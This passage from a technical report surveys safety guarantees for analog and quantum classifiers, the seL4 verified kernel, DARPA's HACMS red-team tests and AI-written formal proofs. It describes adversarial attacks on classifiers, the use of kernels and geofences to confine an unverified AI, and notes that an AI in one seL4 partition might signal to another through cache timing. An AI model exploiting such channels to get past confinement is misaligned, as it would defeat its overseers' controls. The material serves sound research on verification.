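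An average over the attacks that have been tried is not a guarantee, because a stronger attack may exist. Noise can also both prevent and cause failures. Suppose an attacker finds an input that gives the neuron an exact score of −0.01, so a noiseless cart would never brake. If the chip's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the cart brakes 31% of the time, and the attack's success rate falls from 100% to 69%. But on an input with an exact score of +0.01, where a noiseless cart would always brake, the noisy cart fails to brake 31% of the time, even without an attacker.

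In the drift simulations, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week, while its resistance to attack tended to increase. The attack success rate counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, so the chip can appear more resistant as it becomes less accurate. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as devices improve, although designers could add noise on purpose.

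### Bounds over a range of weights

A verifier can allow for faulty weights by treating each one as a range, much as it treats the inputs. The difficulty is that from the second layer on, both the weight and the number it multiplies are uncertain. If a weight w can be wrong by δ and the incoming value x by D, the product can be wrong by up to

|w|D + |x|δ + δD.

The second term alone is large in a wide layer. With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and δ = 0.03, it is 30 for each neuron.

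*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives worst-case limits on a classifier's margin when the weights of one layer, selected layers or all layers change. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that can alter a prediction. The formula uses a Lipschitz constant like the one in the floating-point certificates, but for changes to the weights instead of the inputs. For the neuron at its worst corner, this constant is √(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5, so the three stored numbers must move by a combined distance of at least 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067, before the score can reach 0.

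To use such a result on a chip, an engineer needs a hard limit on the errors. Write-verify sets one for programming errors, but Gaussian read noise has no limit. *CorrectNet* (Eldebiky, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how a worst-case method can become a statistical one when a hard limit is missing. It trains each layer not to amplify errors from earlier layers, and assumes that random variation multiplies each weight by no more than the mean factor plus three standard deviations. In its model, if the logarithm of the factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 0.4% of the weights exceed that limit, or about 3,700 in a network with a million weights. Together with small correcting circuits, the method restored accuracy from as low as 1.69% to over 95% of the original, but it does not provide a certificate.

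### Bounds with a stated probability

If the noise follows a known distribution, a calculation can show how often the property fails. Suppose each of the neuron's stored numbers has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2%. The score at the worst corner then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(1² + 1² + 0.1²), or about 0.028. The score falls below 0 with a probability of about 0.0002, or one in 4,800.

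The effect on the warehouse depends on when the errors arise. If they arise during programming, about one cart in 4,800 fails in that situation almost every time and the others never do, so testing each chip would find the bad one. If the errors recur at every use, every cart fails about once in 4,800 such trips, and a short test would probably miss the problem. In the earlier risk calculation, this adds at most 0.2 percentage points per shift, for a total of 1.7%, still under the owners' limit of 2%.

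For a large network, random trials can replace the calculation. LeNet's accuracy never fell below 97.34% in 100,000 trials. If the trials represent the chips that a factory produces, then with 95% confidence, fewer than one chip in 33,000 falls below that figure. The worst-case accuracy can still be 7.35%, because random trials can miss very rare outcomes.

Some researchers hope to reach much smaller probabilities by assuming that the outputs are Gaussian. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) found in simulation that changes in networks' outputs fit that distribution well, but it leaves a mathematical proof to future work. Yan and colleagues illustrate the finding with 10,000 draws for one image. A good fit over 10,000 draws is weak evidence about events that happen once in a billion draws, which a safety claim may need to cover.

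The noise model can also go out of date. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* that noise in analog hardware changes with temperature and age and differs between devices. In their simulations, a network trained for one noise level lost accuracy as the noise moved away from that level. Over a range of levels, training with varying noise achieved 97.3% of the best attainable score on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.3% for training at a fixed level. Varying the noise makes a network more tolerant, but a failure probability calculated for one noise level still doesn't apply at another. If the neuron's noise rises from 2% to 3%, its chance of failure at the worst corner rises from one in 4,800 to about one in 107, and the addition to the warehouse's risk rises from 0.2 to 9.4 percentage points.

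### Testing each chip, and testing it again

Yan and colleagues conclude that manufacturers may have to check every programmed chip in safety-critical uses, because a random sample could miss a disastrous one. An engineer could do a stronger check by adapting the procedure that Lammie and colleagues gave their attacker to estimate the weights a chip actually holds. The engineer could then run a verifier on those weights, with a small allowance for measurement error and read noise.

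This would accept some chips that a general limit rejects. A chip that stores all three of the neuron's numbers 6% too low is outside the 4.8% limit, but its worst score is 0.94 − 0.94 + 0.094 = 0.094, so the property holds comfortably. A proof of this kind would cover only one chip, and only for as long as its weights did not change.

Drift can invalidate such a proof over time. If a digital circuit adds the constant, and the conductances for 2 and −1 have fallen by fractions d₁ and d₂, the worst score is 0.1 − (d₁ − d₂). Equal drift, however large, therefore does no harm, but the property fails once the first device has lost 10 percentage points more than the second. This can happen because the rate of drift in phase-change memory depends on the stored value and varies between devices.

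Lammie and colleagues note that the effects of drift grow with the logarithm of time. A chip therefore changes about as much between one day and one week after programming as it does over the next six weeks, so the intervals between tests could lengthen. Reprogramming restores the original values, but it restarts the drift and wears out the devices. Yan and colleagues report that ferroelectric memory, another candidate for these chips, typically lasts about 100,000 writes. Reprogramming a device every hour with ten pulses would reach that limit in about 14 months.

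The periodic renewals that the framework paper suggested would therefore have to recheck the network's own weights as well as the world model.

### Computing with light

Photonic chips encode numbers in light instead of electric current and compute weighted sums by splitting and recombining beams. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a two-layer network that was 91.7% accurate on digital hardware reached 76.7% on a photonic array. That was an early device, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

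Guarantees for photonic chips would be calculated in much the same way as for electronic analog chips, with optical component settings replacing conductances and light-detector noise replacing read noise. Engineers would need measured limits or distributions for both. There seems to be no published proof that a safety property holds on a physical photonic or electronic analog chip.

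## Quantum classifiers

Quantum classifiers are programs that sort inputs into classes on a quantum computer. A quantum computer's answers would be random even with perfect components, unlike those of an analog chip, which vary because its components are noisy. Guarantees for quantum classifiers therefore concern probabilities.

### The cart's neuron on one qubit

A qubit has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and a register of n qubits has 2ⁿ. Their squared magnitudes are probabilities and add up to 1. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations called gates, each of which multiplies the list of amplitudes by a fixed matrix, so the whole circuit is a linear map.

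One kind of gate rotates a qubit by a chosen angle. A qubit that starts at 0 and rotates by θ has amplitudes cos(θ/2) and sin(θ/2), and successive rotations about the same axis add up. To put the cart's neuron on a quantum computer, an engineer could rotate a qubit by 2a, then by −b, and finally by a quarter turn plus 0.1, with all angles in radians. The total is a quarter turn plus the score s, and the probability of measuring 1 is

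(1 + sin s)/2.

For every score s the neuron can produce, the probability of measuring 1 is above one half exactly when s is positive. The cart can run the circuit many times and brake if it gets more 1s than 0s.

At the worst corner, where s = 0.1, the probability of a 1 is 0.55. With 1,000 runs, the cart fails to brake there about once in 1,200 decisions, and with 2,000 runs about once in 250,000. In the earlier risk calculation, using 1,000 runs would add as much as 0.8 percentage points to the 1.5% total, enough to exceed the owners' limit of 2%. With 2,000 runs the addition is negligible.

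A state with exactly known amplitudes is a pure state. A mixed state describes uncertainty about the amplitudes, for example when a source flips a coin and prepares one of two pure states. For n qubits, a mixed state is a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix. Gates act linearly on these matrices, and so does hardware noise in the standard theory. In this respect quantum noise is easier to handle than analog noise, because a noisy quantum computer still applies one fixed linear map as long as the noise statistics don't change.

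A proof about nearby inputs also needs a measure of how close two states are. One such measure is fidelity, which runs from 0 for states that a measurement can always tell apart to 1 for identical states. For two pure states, it is the probability that one would pass a test for being the other. If two qubits differ by a rotation of δ, their fidelity is cos²(δ/2). The distance between two states is 1 minus their fidelity. Guan, Fang and Ying chose this measure in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers* (2020) partly because the attacker in the quantum case is usually the environment, which disturbs states in ways that nobody knows in advance.

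### Why the exact problem is convex

The property to prove is that the classifier gives the same answer for every state within a certain distance of a given one. The largest distance for which this holds is the robustness radius. Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, explain how to calculate it exactly. For each wrong class, a solver looks for the state σ that minimises

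1 − F(ρ, σ),

where F is the fidelity and ρ is the given state, subject to σ being a valid state for which the wrong class is at least as probable as the original one. The smallest result over all the wrong classes is the radius, and the corresponding σ is a counterexample at any larger distance.

This problem is convex, so a solver can move steadily towards the best answer without getting trapped at a worse one. If two states both make the same wrong class more probable than the correct one, a source that flips a coin to decide which of them to prepare also produces a valid state. Because the circuit and the measurement are linear, the probabilities for this new state are the averages of the original two, so the wrong class is still more probable. The states that fool the classifier into a particular wrong class therefore form a single region without gaps or dents.

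A ReLU network has no such guarantee. In the two-neuron network y = relu(x) + relu(−x), the inputs −1 and 1 both give 1, but the input halfway between them gives 0. If y must stay below 1, the violations lie in two separate regions, and finding one does not help find the other. This is why verifiers for ReLU networks must split the problem into cases, and why the problem is NP-complete. The quantum problem is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, and standard solvers can handle it.

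The comparison makes quantum classifiers look easier to verify than they are, because the two results measure size differently. NP-completeness concerns time as a function of the number of neurons. Guan and Ying's algorithm takes time proportional to N^6.5, where N = 2ⁿ is the number of amplitudes for n qubits, so each extra qubit makes it about 90 times slower. An 8-qubit state is a matrix of 65,536 numbers. A 20-qubit state has about 1.1 trillion, which would take roughly 18 terabytes to store, and the algorithm would take about 3 × 10²³ times as long as for 8 qubits.

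The exact method also requires a full description of the circuit and its noise as a matrix. If an engineer can write out this matrix and run the solver on it, an ordinary computer can also simulate the classifier, so the method works best for classifiers that don't need a quantum computer.

The problem is no longer convex if the attacker can use only pure states, because choosing randomly between two pure states generally gives a mixed one. It is then NP-hard in general. Verification against mixed states also covers the pure ones, but it may reject a classifier that no pure state can fool.

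### A certificate from repeated runs

Guan and Ying also give a lower bound on the radius that requires no description of the circuit. If the most probable class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no state within a distance of

½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

can change the answer. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are 0.894 and 0.447. Their difference is 0.447, its square is 0.2, and half of that is 0.1. Every state with a fidelity above 0.9 to the original therefore gets the same answer.

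The bound holds because measuring two states cannot make them easier to tell apart. If another state gives the two classes probabilities q₁ and q₂, the fidelity of the states is at most (√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂))². For the answer to change, q₂ must be at least as large as q₁. With p₁ = 0.8, the closest such case is q₁ = q₂ = 0.5, where the expression equals 0.9.

An engineer can estimate the probabilities by running the classifier repeatedly on the same input, and the estimates include the effects of the machine's noise. Because the probabilities are estimates, the guarantee is statistical. If 800 of 1,000 runs give the first class, the true probability is at least about 0.775 with 97.5% confidence, which lowers the certified distance from 0.1 to 0.082. With 80 of 100 runs, the distance falls to about 0.05. As Guan and colleagues point out, each measurement changes the input state, so the engineer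 needs many copies.

For the cart, one such test can cover the whole property. At the middle of the stated ranges, s is 0.25 and the probability of a 1 is 0.62. If 62% of 1,000 runs give a 1, the certified distance is about 0.009. Moving from the middle to any corner of the ranges rotates the qubit by at most 0.15, a distance of 0.0056. This is less than the certified distance, so the answer stays "brake" across the ranges. The engineer has to trust the rotations that encode a and b, but doesn't need to know the final rotation or the noise.

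A stability certificate can still be issued for a wrong answer, however, because a qubit in state 1 can decay to 0 before it is measured. If that happens in more than about 9% of runs, 0 becomes the more frequent result at the worst corner, and adding runs makes it more likely that the cart will not brake.

### VeriQR

*VeriQR* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that implements Guan and Ying's methods. The tool runs on an ordinary computer, reads a circuit in a standard format, and can add simulated noise. Its quick check uses only the lower bound, while its exact check then solves a semidefinite program for each state that the bound could not certify. The quick check is sound but incomplete in the usual terms, since it can fail to certify a robust state, although Lin and colleagues call it "complete".

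| Classifier, without noise | Qubits | Permitted distance | Certified by the quick check | Certified by the exact check | Time for the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a single qubit | 1 | 0.001 | 88.1% | 90% | 2.4 seconds |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.005 | 98.8% | 100% | 0.5 seconds |
| Phases of a quantum system | 4 | 0.005 | 86.4% | 100% | 6.5 seconds |
| Phases of a quantum system | 8 | 0.005 | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3 seconds |
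| T-shirts and ankle boots | 8 | 0.001 | 90.6% | 97.4% | 25 seconds |
| Handwritten 1s and 3s | 8 | 0.003 | 93.8% | 96.0% | 19 seconds |

The quick check took less than 0.1 seconds in every case and missed at most 14 percentage points. The exact check was faster for 8 qubits than for 4 on the phase-recognition task, probably because the quick check had left it fewer states to solve.

VeriQR can also check a property of the whole model that is not tied to particular inputs. It calculates a Lipschitz constant, which bounds the change in output probabilities relative to the change in the input state. No quantum operation can make states easier to tell apart, so this constant never exceeds 1, whereas the constants of ordinary neural networks can be very large. VeriQR calculated the constant for models with up to 20 qubits by storing the circuit as a network of small linked arrays. The 20-qubit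 cases took between 70 seconds and 77 minutes. Without these arrays, VeriQR timed out after two hours on every model with 16 or 20 qubits.

Simulated noise lowered this constant, to 0.83 for one 20-qubit model with heavy noise, which Lin and colleagues describe as an improvement in robustness. In the checks on individual inputs, though, noise either left the share of certified states unchanged or reduced it. Both results make sense because noise pushes all output probabilities closer together, which gives an attacker less influence on them but also leaves the classifier a smaller margin. A model that always gave both classes a probability of one half would have a constant of 0 but would be useless.

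### Encoding ordinary data

These guarantees concern states close to the input state. That suits a classifier whose input is a quantum system, but a camera image or a radar reading must first be encoded as a quantum state, and the encoding isn't linear. *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits* (Assolini, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) studies how this encoding affects verification. A variational quantum circuit has gates with adjustable angles, which an ordinary computer tunes during training much as it tunes the weights of a neural network.

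In a common encoding, each input number x sets the angle of a rotation, which produces the amplitudes cos(x/2) and sin(x/2). The trained gates that follow are linear, but the states that correspond to inputs lie on a curved surface. An equal mixture of two encoded images is a valid quantum state but not an encoded image, so the convexity argument no longer applies.

Assolini and colleagues prove that verification for such inputs is NP-hard, using the same kind of logic puzzle as the proof for ReLU networks. Each true-or-false variable gets a qubit, which the encoding rotates by half a turn for true and does not rotate for false. Gates that carry out ordinary logic then set an output qubit to 1 if every clause is true, so finding an input that produces a 1 solves the puzzle. Angles in between do not affect the proof, because they only produce combinations of true-or-false assignments, and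 the output can be 1 only if at least one of these solves the puzzle.

The bound on distances still gives a conservative guarantee. Suppose an image has 16 pixels and each pixel sets the rotation angle of its own qubit. If every angle changes by up to 0.16, the distance between the old and new states stays within 0.1, so a certificate for 0.1 covers all such changes. With 169 pixels, the same certificate covers changes of only up to 0.05 per pixel. This method is quick, but it loses precision as images grow.

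Assolini and colleagues take a more direct approach and propagate intervals through the circuit, as verifiers for ordinary networks do. The squared amplitudes must add up to 1, but separate intervals ignore this constraint. For the cart's qubit, after the rotations for a and b, the amplitude for 0 lies between 0.989 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives 0.933 to 1.061. After the last rotation, the lower limit on the probability of a 1 is 0.48, so the tool can't prove that the cart brakes. Using the constraint would raise the limit to 0.54, which is enough to prove it.

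They reduce the problem in three ways. They cut off impossible amplitudes and probabilities, multiply the trained gates into a single matrix before applying it to the intervals, and split the input ranges. In one example, two flower measurements could each vary by 0.5. The calculated probability of the correct class ran from 0.448 to an impossible 1.108, and that of the other class reached 0.462, so the ranges overlapped. Splitting one input range in half raised the lower limit to 0.461 and cut the other class's upper limit to 0.444, so the ranges no longer overlapped and the proof succeeded. Splitting also works for the cart, where halving both ranges keeps the probability of a 1 above 0.51 in all four pieces.

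Assolini and colleagues tested four trained circuits on 10 inputs each and searched for the largest change they could prove harmless. For circuits that classify flowers from four measurements, the average was 0.124 for one with 100% accuracy and 0.075 for one with 76%. For circuits that classify handwritten digits reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, the average was 0.0048 for one that tells 0 from 1 and 0.0022 for one that tells 2 from 6. These proofs cover only the ideal circuit, not errors in the quantum device, which Assolini and colleagues mention as a separate source of trouble.

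### Twenty qubits on a superconducting chip

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, tested the measured bound on a physical machine. Ji Guan, a co-author, helped to derive the bound. The team trained a circuit with 40 layers of gates and 181 adjustable parameters on a row of 20 qubits in a 72-qubit chip, and obtained the answer by measuring a single output qubit.

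One task was to tell handwritten Qs from Ts in 600 images reduced to 15 × 15 pixels, with the circuit using the central 169 pixels of each. The classifier got 96% of the test images right. The other task was to decide whether a 20-qubit entangled state was "excited", meaning disturbed by a rotation of more than a quarter turn. The classifier got all of these states right.

Zhang and colleagues tested how tight the certified bound was by attacking the classifiers on the chip. They first measured which input features affected the output most. For the letters, 15% of the pixels accounted for about 90% of the effect, so they changed only those. They then strengthened the attack on each input until the two classes were equally probable, and measured how far the output qubit's state had moved. For 10 inputs per task, this distance exceeded the certified bound by an average of 0.00296 for the letters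 and 0.00325 for the entangled states. They conclude that the bound is tight.

That conclusion holds only for the output qubit. Guan and Ying define the distance between input states, but Zhang and colleagues measured it on the output qubit. For a single qubit, the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest undecided state if the qubit takes the shortest route there. The close agreement therefore shows that the attacks moved the output qubit along nearly the shortest route, but it is little evidence of how far the 20-qubit input had to move. A circuit can't increase the distance between states, so the certificate remains valid for inputs, but it could be far more conservative than the experiment suggests. Computing the exact radius would settle this, but that is infeasible at 20 qubits.

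The circuit for the letters has no separate input state. It adds each pixel's value to one of its adjustable angles, so the image enters at many points, and changing the image changes the circuit. A bound on distances between input states therefore doesn't give a limit on how much the pixels may change.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on 200 attacked examples per task. Guan and Ying report that, for the least robust fifth of the inputs, this raised the average certified bound 4.2-fold for the letters and 4.7-fold for the entangled states. Accuracy on ordinary letters fell to 88%.

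Zhang and colleagues claim that noise makes quantum classifiers more resistant to attack than ordinary networks. On their score, 0.5 means that an attack has no effect. Before retraining, the quantum classifier scored 0.0089 on the letters, over 64 times as much as an ordinary network of similar size. They infer that noise made the difference because neither kind of network was consistently better in simulations without it.

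The evidence for this is weak. It is a comparison of the simulated scores, around 0.07, with the 0.33 that the chip reached after retraining. Before retraining, the chip scored lower than the simulations. An ordinary network with 167 parameters also scored 0.075 in the simulations, but at most 0.00014 in the main comparison if the factor of 64 is right, so the score must depend heavily on the set-up.

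Even if noise weakens attacks, it also weakens certificates. If each layer loses 2% of the signal, 45% remains after 40 layers. A probability of 0.8 then becomes 0.63, and the certified distance falls from 0.1 to 0.018.

### The scale of the demonstrations

All the verified classifiers are tiny. The one on the chip has 181 parameters, compared with 13,000 in each of the aircraft networks that verifiers can check in seconds. They sort inputs such as images, flower measurements and quantum states into classes. None of them chooses actions, so there was no world model to verify them against. Nobody has shown that such verification works for a quantum system of the scale or autonomy that guaranteed safe AI is meant for. The verified property is also narrow, because it guarantees that the answer stays the same near a particular input, not that the answer is right or safe.

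The same methods won't be enough for larger machines. The exact method fails on problems that ordinary computers can't simulate, which are the problems that make a quantum computer worth building. The bound from repeated runs would still work, but only around inputs that somebody has run, and only while the machine behaves as it did during the test. Guan and Ying list changing noise and calibration drift among the open problems. VeriQR still runs in simulation, and they want to extend it to run directly on quantum hardware. They also call for the same tests on trapped ions, neutral atoms and photonic systems, whose noise differs from that of superconducting chips.

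## Verified software and proof-checked outputs

A proof about a quantum, spiking or analog network has to account for the machine that runs it. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the network unverified and proving properties of its outputs. The AI writes a program or plan and a proof that it meets a specification, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. The check on the cart's speed proposals was a simple version of this, because one calculation settled each proposal. A program has to work on inputs that nobody has tried, so the AI has to supply a proof that covers every possible input.

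### A speed limiter and its proof

Suppose the warehouse's engineers ask an AI to write the program that limits the cart's speed. Speeds are whole numbers of centimetres per second and distances whole numbers of centimetres. With the deceleration from before, 2 metres per second squared, a cart at speed p needs p²/400 centimetres to stop. For a proposed speed p and a free distance x, the AI's program is:

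if p × p ≤ 400 × x, return p; otherwise return 0.

The specification requires that, whenever p and x are at least 0, the returned speed r satisfies r × r ≤ 400 × x. The proof has two cases. If the test succeeds, r equals p, which satisfies the inequality because that is what the test checks. If the test fails, r is 0, and 0 ≤ 400 × x because x is not negative. A checker such as Lean confirms that no case is missing and that every step follows from an accepted rule.

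This proof uses ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. On a cheap controller with 16-bit registers, 256 × 256 = 65,536 is one more than a register can hold, so the result wraps around to 0. With an obstacle 1 metre ahead, the program compares 0 with 40,000 and approves a speed of 2.56 metres per second, although the cart would need 1.64 metres to stop. An attempt to prove the 16-bit program safe would have failed, and the AI would have had to limit p or use wider registers.

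### What seL4's developers proved

seL4, the kernel whose trusted base was described at the start of this report, has the longest record of use of any verified software. Its main job is to keep the programs on a computer separate, so that a fault or an intruder in one cannot affect the others. People wrote nearly all of the original proofs by hand, in a proof assistant that uses the word "sorry" to mark a missing proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

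The proof of seL4's functional correctness showed that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the developers then proved properties of the specification, including that seL4 can stop a program from reading or changing data without permission. A separate tool compares the compiled program with the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

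The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, and the proofs now run to well over a million lines. Heiser considers this no more expensive than conventional engineering for high-assurance software, but worthwhile only for something as reusable as a kernel. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as large takes about four times the work.

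### Professional attackers against verified aircraft

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested verified software against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. The attackers, known as the Red Team, had six weeks for each assessment and full access to the source code and design documents.

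The Red Team began with the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines in total, writing much of it in a new programming language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the software was memory-safe, that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it would eventually pass every valid message it received to the motor controller. The Red Team attacked the rebuilt software and this time did not get in.

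In the next phase, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the verified code and the other for Linux and an unverified camera application. The Red Team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition and attacked from there during a flight. They destroyed the camera application but could not leave the partition, and the aircraft kept flying normally. The helicopter, with a similar set-up, also withstood the Red Team. The last phase added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The geofence still worked when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera arrived with it already installed.

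Six weeks of testing without a break-in doesn't rule out a flaw that another team might have found. The researchers had also added authentication, which the original quadcopter lacked, so the proofs don't account for all of the improvement. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that needed physical access. Within those limits the evidence is strong, because attackers of the same kind had broken into every vehicle beforehand. Heiser adds that in 2021 DARPA invited visitors at a hacking conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

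An unverified AI could replace the Linux partition. The kernel would confine it regardless of what it computed, and a monitor like the geofence would limit what the AI's commands could do to the vehicle.

### One kernel, several processor families

A kernel sets up memory protection and saves registers directly on the processor, and each processor family does this differently, so the proofs have to be extended for each family. seL4 Summit (2026) lists a talk on the move to 64-bit Arm processors, which brought virtual processors into the security proofs for the first time. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, seL4 Foundation announcements and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describe the state of the proofs in 2026.

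| Processor family | C code matches the specification | Programs cannot read or change each other's data without permission | Compiled program matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

The fast path is an optimised route for messages between programs. Even within a processor family, the results hold only for particular settings. For example, of two Armv7 boards without virtualisation, one has every proof in the table and the other has only the functional correctness proof.

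Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, pointed out in 2022 that any improvement to the kernel's code requires updating the proofs for every verified configuration. Moving the verified kernel between boards in the same family is becoming easier. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists support for verifying the kernel on all Arm platforms as available, and the foundation aims to let people without verification expertise do such ports. The roadmap schedules the multicore project for completion in late 2028.

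Proofs about timing depend even more on the chip. The developers calculated the longest time any kernel operation could take on an older Arm processor. That analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, and Heiser reports that the team has recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

### Faults outside the model

The assumptions behind seL4's proofs have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug in every earlier version for certain 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. A program with enough authority could crash the system by asking the kernel to do maintenance on the cache, the processor's small fast memory, for an area of memory no longer in use. The proofs did not rule out the bug because they assume that cache maintenance works. The next release fixed more problems in code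 the proofs don't cover, including some that the AI company Anthropic had reported.

Fisher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. In 2011, random testing found bugs in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware, but six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle part. Both cases support the remark that a formal guarantee leaves doubt mainly about its assumptions.

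A fault can also occur in a chip that normally matches its model. Suppose the limiter approves 150 centimetres per second with 1 metre free, and radiation then flips the bit worth 64 in the register that holds the speed. The motors receive a command for 214 centimetres per second, and at that speed the cart needs 1.14 metres to stop. Operators of large server fleets have also found processors that occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error. Such defects are rare, but they turn up regularly among hundreds of thousands of machines.

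Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, and two processors that compare their results can catch many wrong calculations. A proof checker is easier to protect from hardware faults than a controller, because anyone can recheck the same proof later on another machine. If hardware faults make a checker accept a particular bad proof in one run out of a million, two independent runs will both accept it one time in a trillion. Two chips of the same design may share a defect, so a second run gives stronger assurance on a chip of a different design.

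Timing leaks can occur even if every calculation is correct. Two programs on one processor share its cache, so one program's activity pushes out the other's data and slows its next memory accesses. By timing those accesses, the second program can learn something about the first without reading its memory. seL4's confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, and the developers acknowledge that the model omits timing channels. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) presents work towards verified protection against such leaks. Until that protection exists, an AI confined to one partition might be able to signal to a program in another without contradicting any theorem about the kernel.

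### AI and the cost of proof

Eleven person-years is too much for most software, but AI has been reducing the labour, with early gains in machine-checked mathematics. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues report in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) that in August 2025 the AI system Seed-Prover proved 78.1% of a collection of past olympiad problems. With a separate geometry engine, it also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

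Bursuc and colleagues tested the same ability on software, in a task they call vericoding. A language model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. In one task, the program must add two numbers written as lists of binary digits, and the specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum. Models usually had five attempts and could use the checker's error messages. They solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many routine steps, while Lean generally needs a more detailed proof. The mix of tasks also differed between languages, so the figures don't rank them exactly.

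They also report that success on an older Dafny test rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of problems solved by at least one of the models, while the best single model solved about 89%. The test only requires models to add missing hints to existing programs.

Larger systems are harder to verify because one missing proof leaves the whole system unverified. On *Vero* (2026), a test with 43 complete software projects, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. Stronger models have appeared since. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), an AI prover found proofs for 341 of 660 theorems from seL4, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. seL4's proofs have been public since 2014, so the model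 may have seen some in training.

Experts working with AI agents have gone further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that runs on several cores at once, starting from the compiled bytes and the official model of the RISC-V instruction set. They proved, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official hardware model. Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it takes more effort than developing code and proof together.

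*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that turns web programs into machine code while they run. Attackers often target such engines because one wrong assumption about a value's type can let them corrupt memory. Guided by one researcher, AI agents wrote both the engine and a proof that no input can crash it. An AI agent also wrote the report, and the proofs are not yet public, so outsiders have not been able to check them.

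| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | 8,500 | 200,000 | 24 | 11 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days |
| SafeJIT | 6,500 | 485,000 | 75 | Four weeks |

The comparison is rough because the projects proved different things with different tools. If its two authors did all the human work and took no days off, the xv6 proof took 204 person-days, about one working year. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, gives its developers' own estimate that cost fell by a factor of 20 to 40. The xv6 figure makes a reduction of at least tenfold believable. AI-written proofs are also extremely long, but people don't need to read them if the checker is sound and the top-level theorem states the property they want.

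### Correct proofs of wrong specifications

A program that always returns 0 meets the limiter's specification, but the cart never moves. The engineers can rule this out by also requiring r = p whenever p × p ≤ 400 × x. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions like this in a sample from their own collection. Some came from faulty automatic translation and others from people who had left out part of what they wanted.

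A wrong specification can also be dangerous. Suppose the laser scanner reports millimetres and the specification assumes centimetres. When an obstacle is 1 metre ahead, x is 1,000, which the program treats as 10 metres. It then approves any speed up to 6.32 metres per second, at which the cart needs 10 metres to stop. The proof is still correct, and a checker would accept it on any computer.

The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification (checking whether developers built the system correctly) from validation (checking whether they built the right system). Validation cannot be fully proved because, as Heiser explains, people's expectations of a specification are informal. Developers can narrow the gap between the specification and those expectations by proving further properties of the specification, as seL4's developers did.

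Real defects have gone undetected in this way. In the project behind *The Prover Is the Judge*, a routine for deriving cryptographic keys had a transposition error and still passed every proof requirement, and an encoder worked for only one set of parameters. Such proofs still rule out memory errors and other faults that the specification covers, but a "verified" label can discourage the testing that would have found the mistake. The saved labour would be better used for reading and testing specifications.

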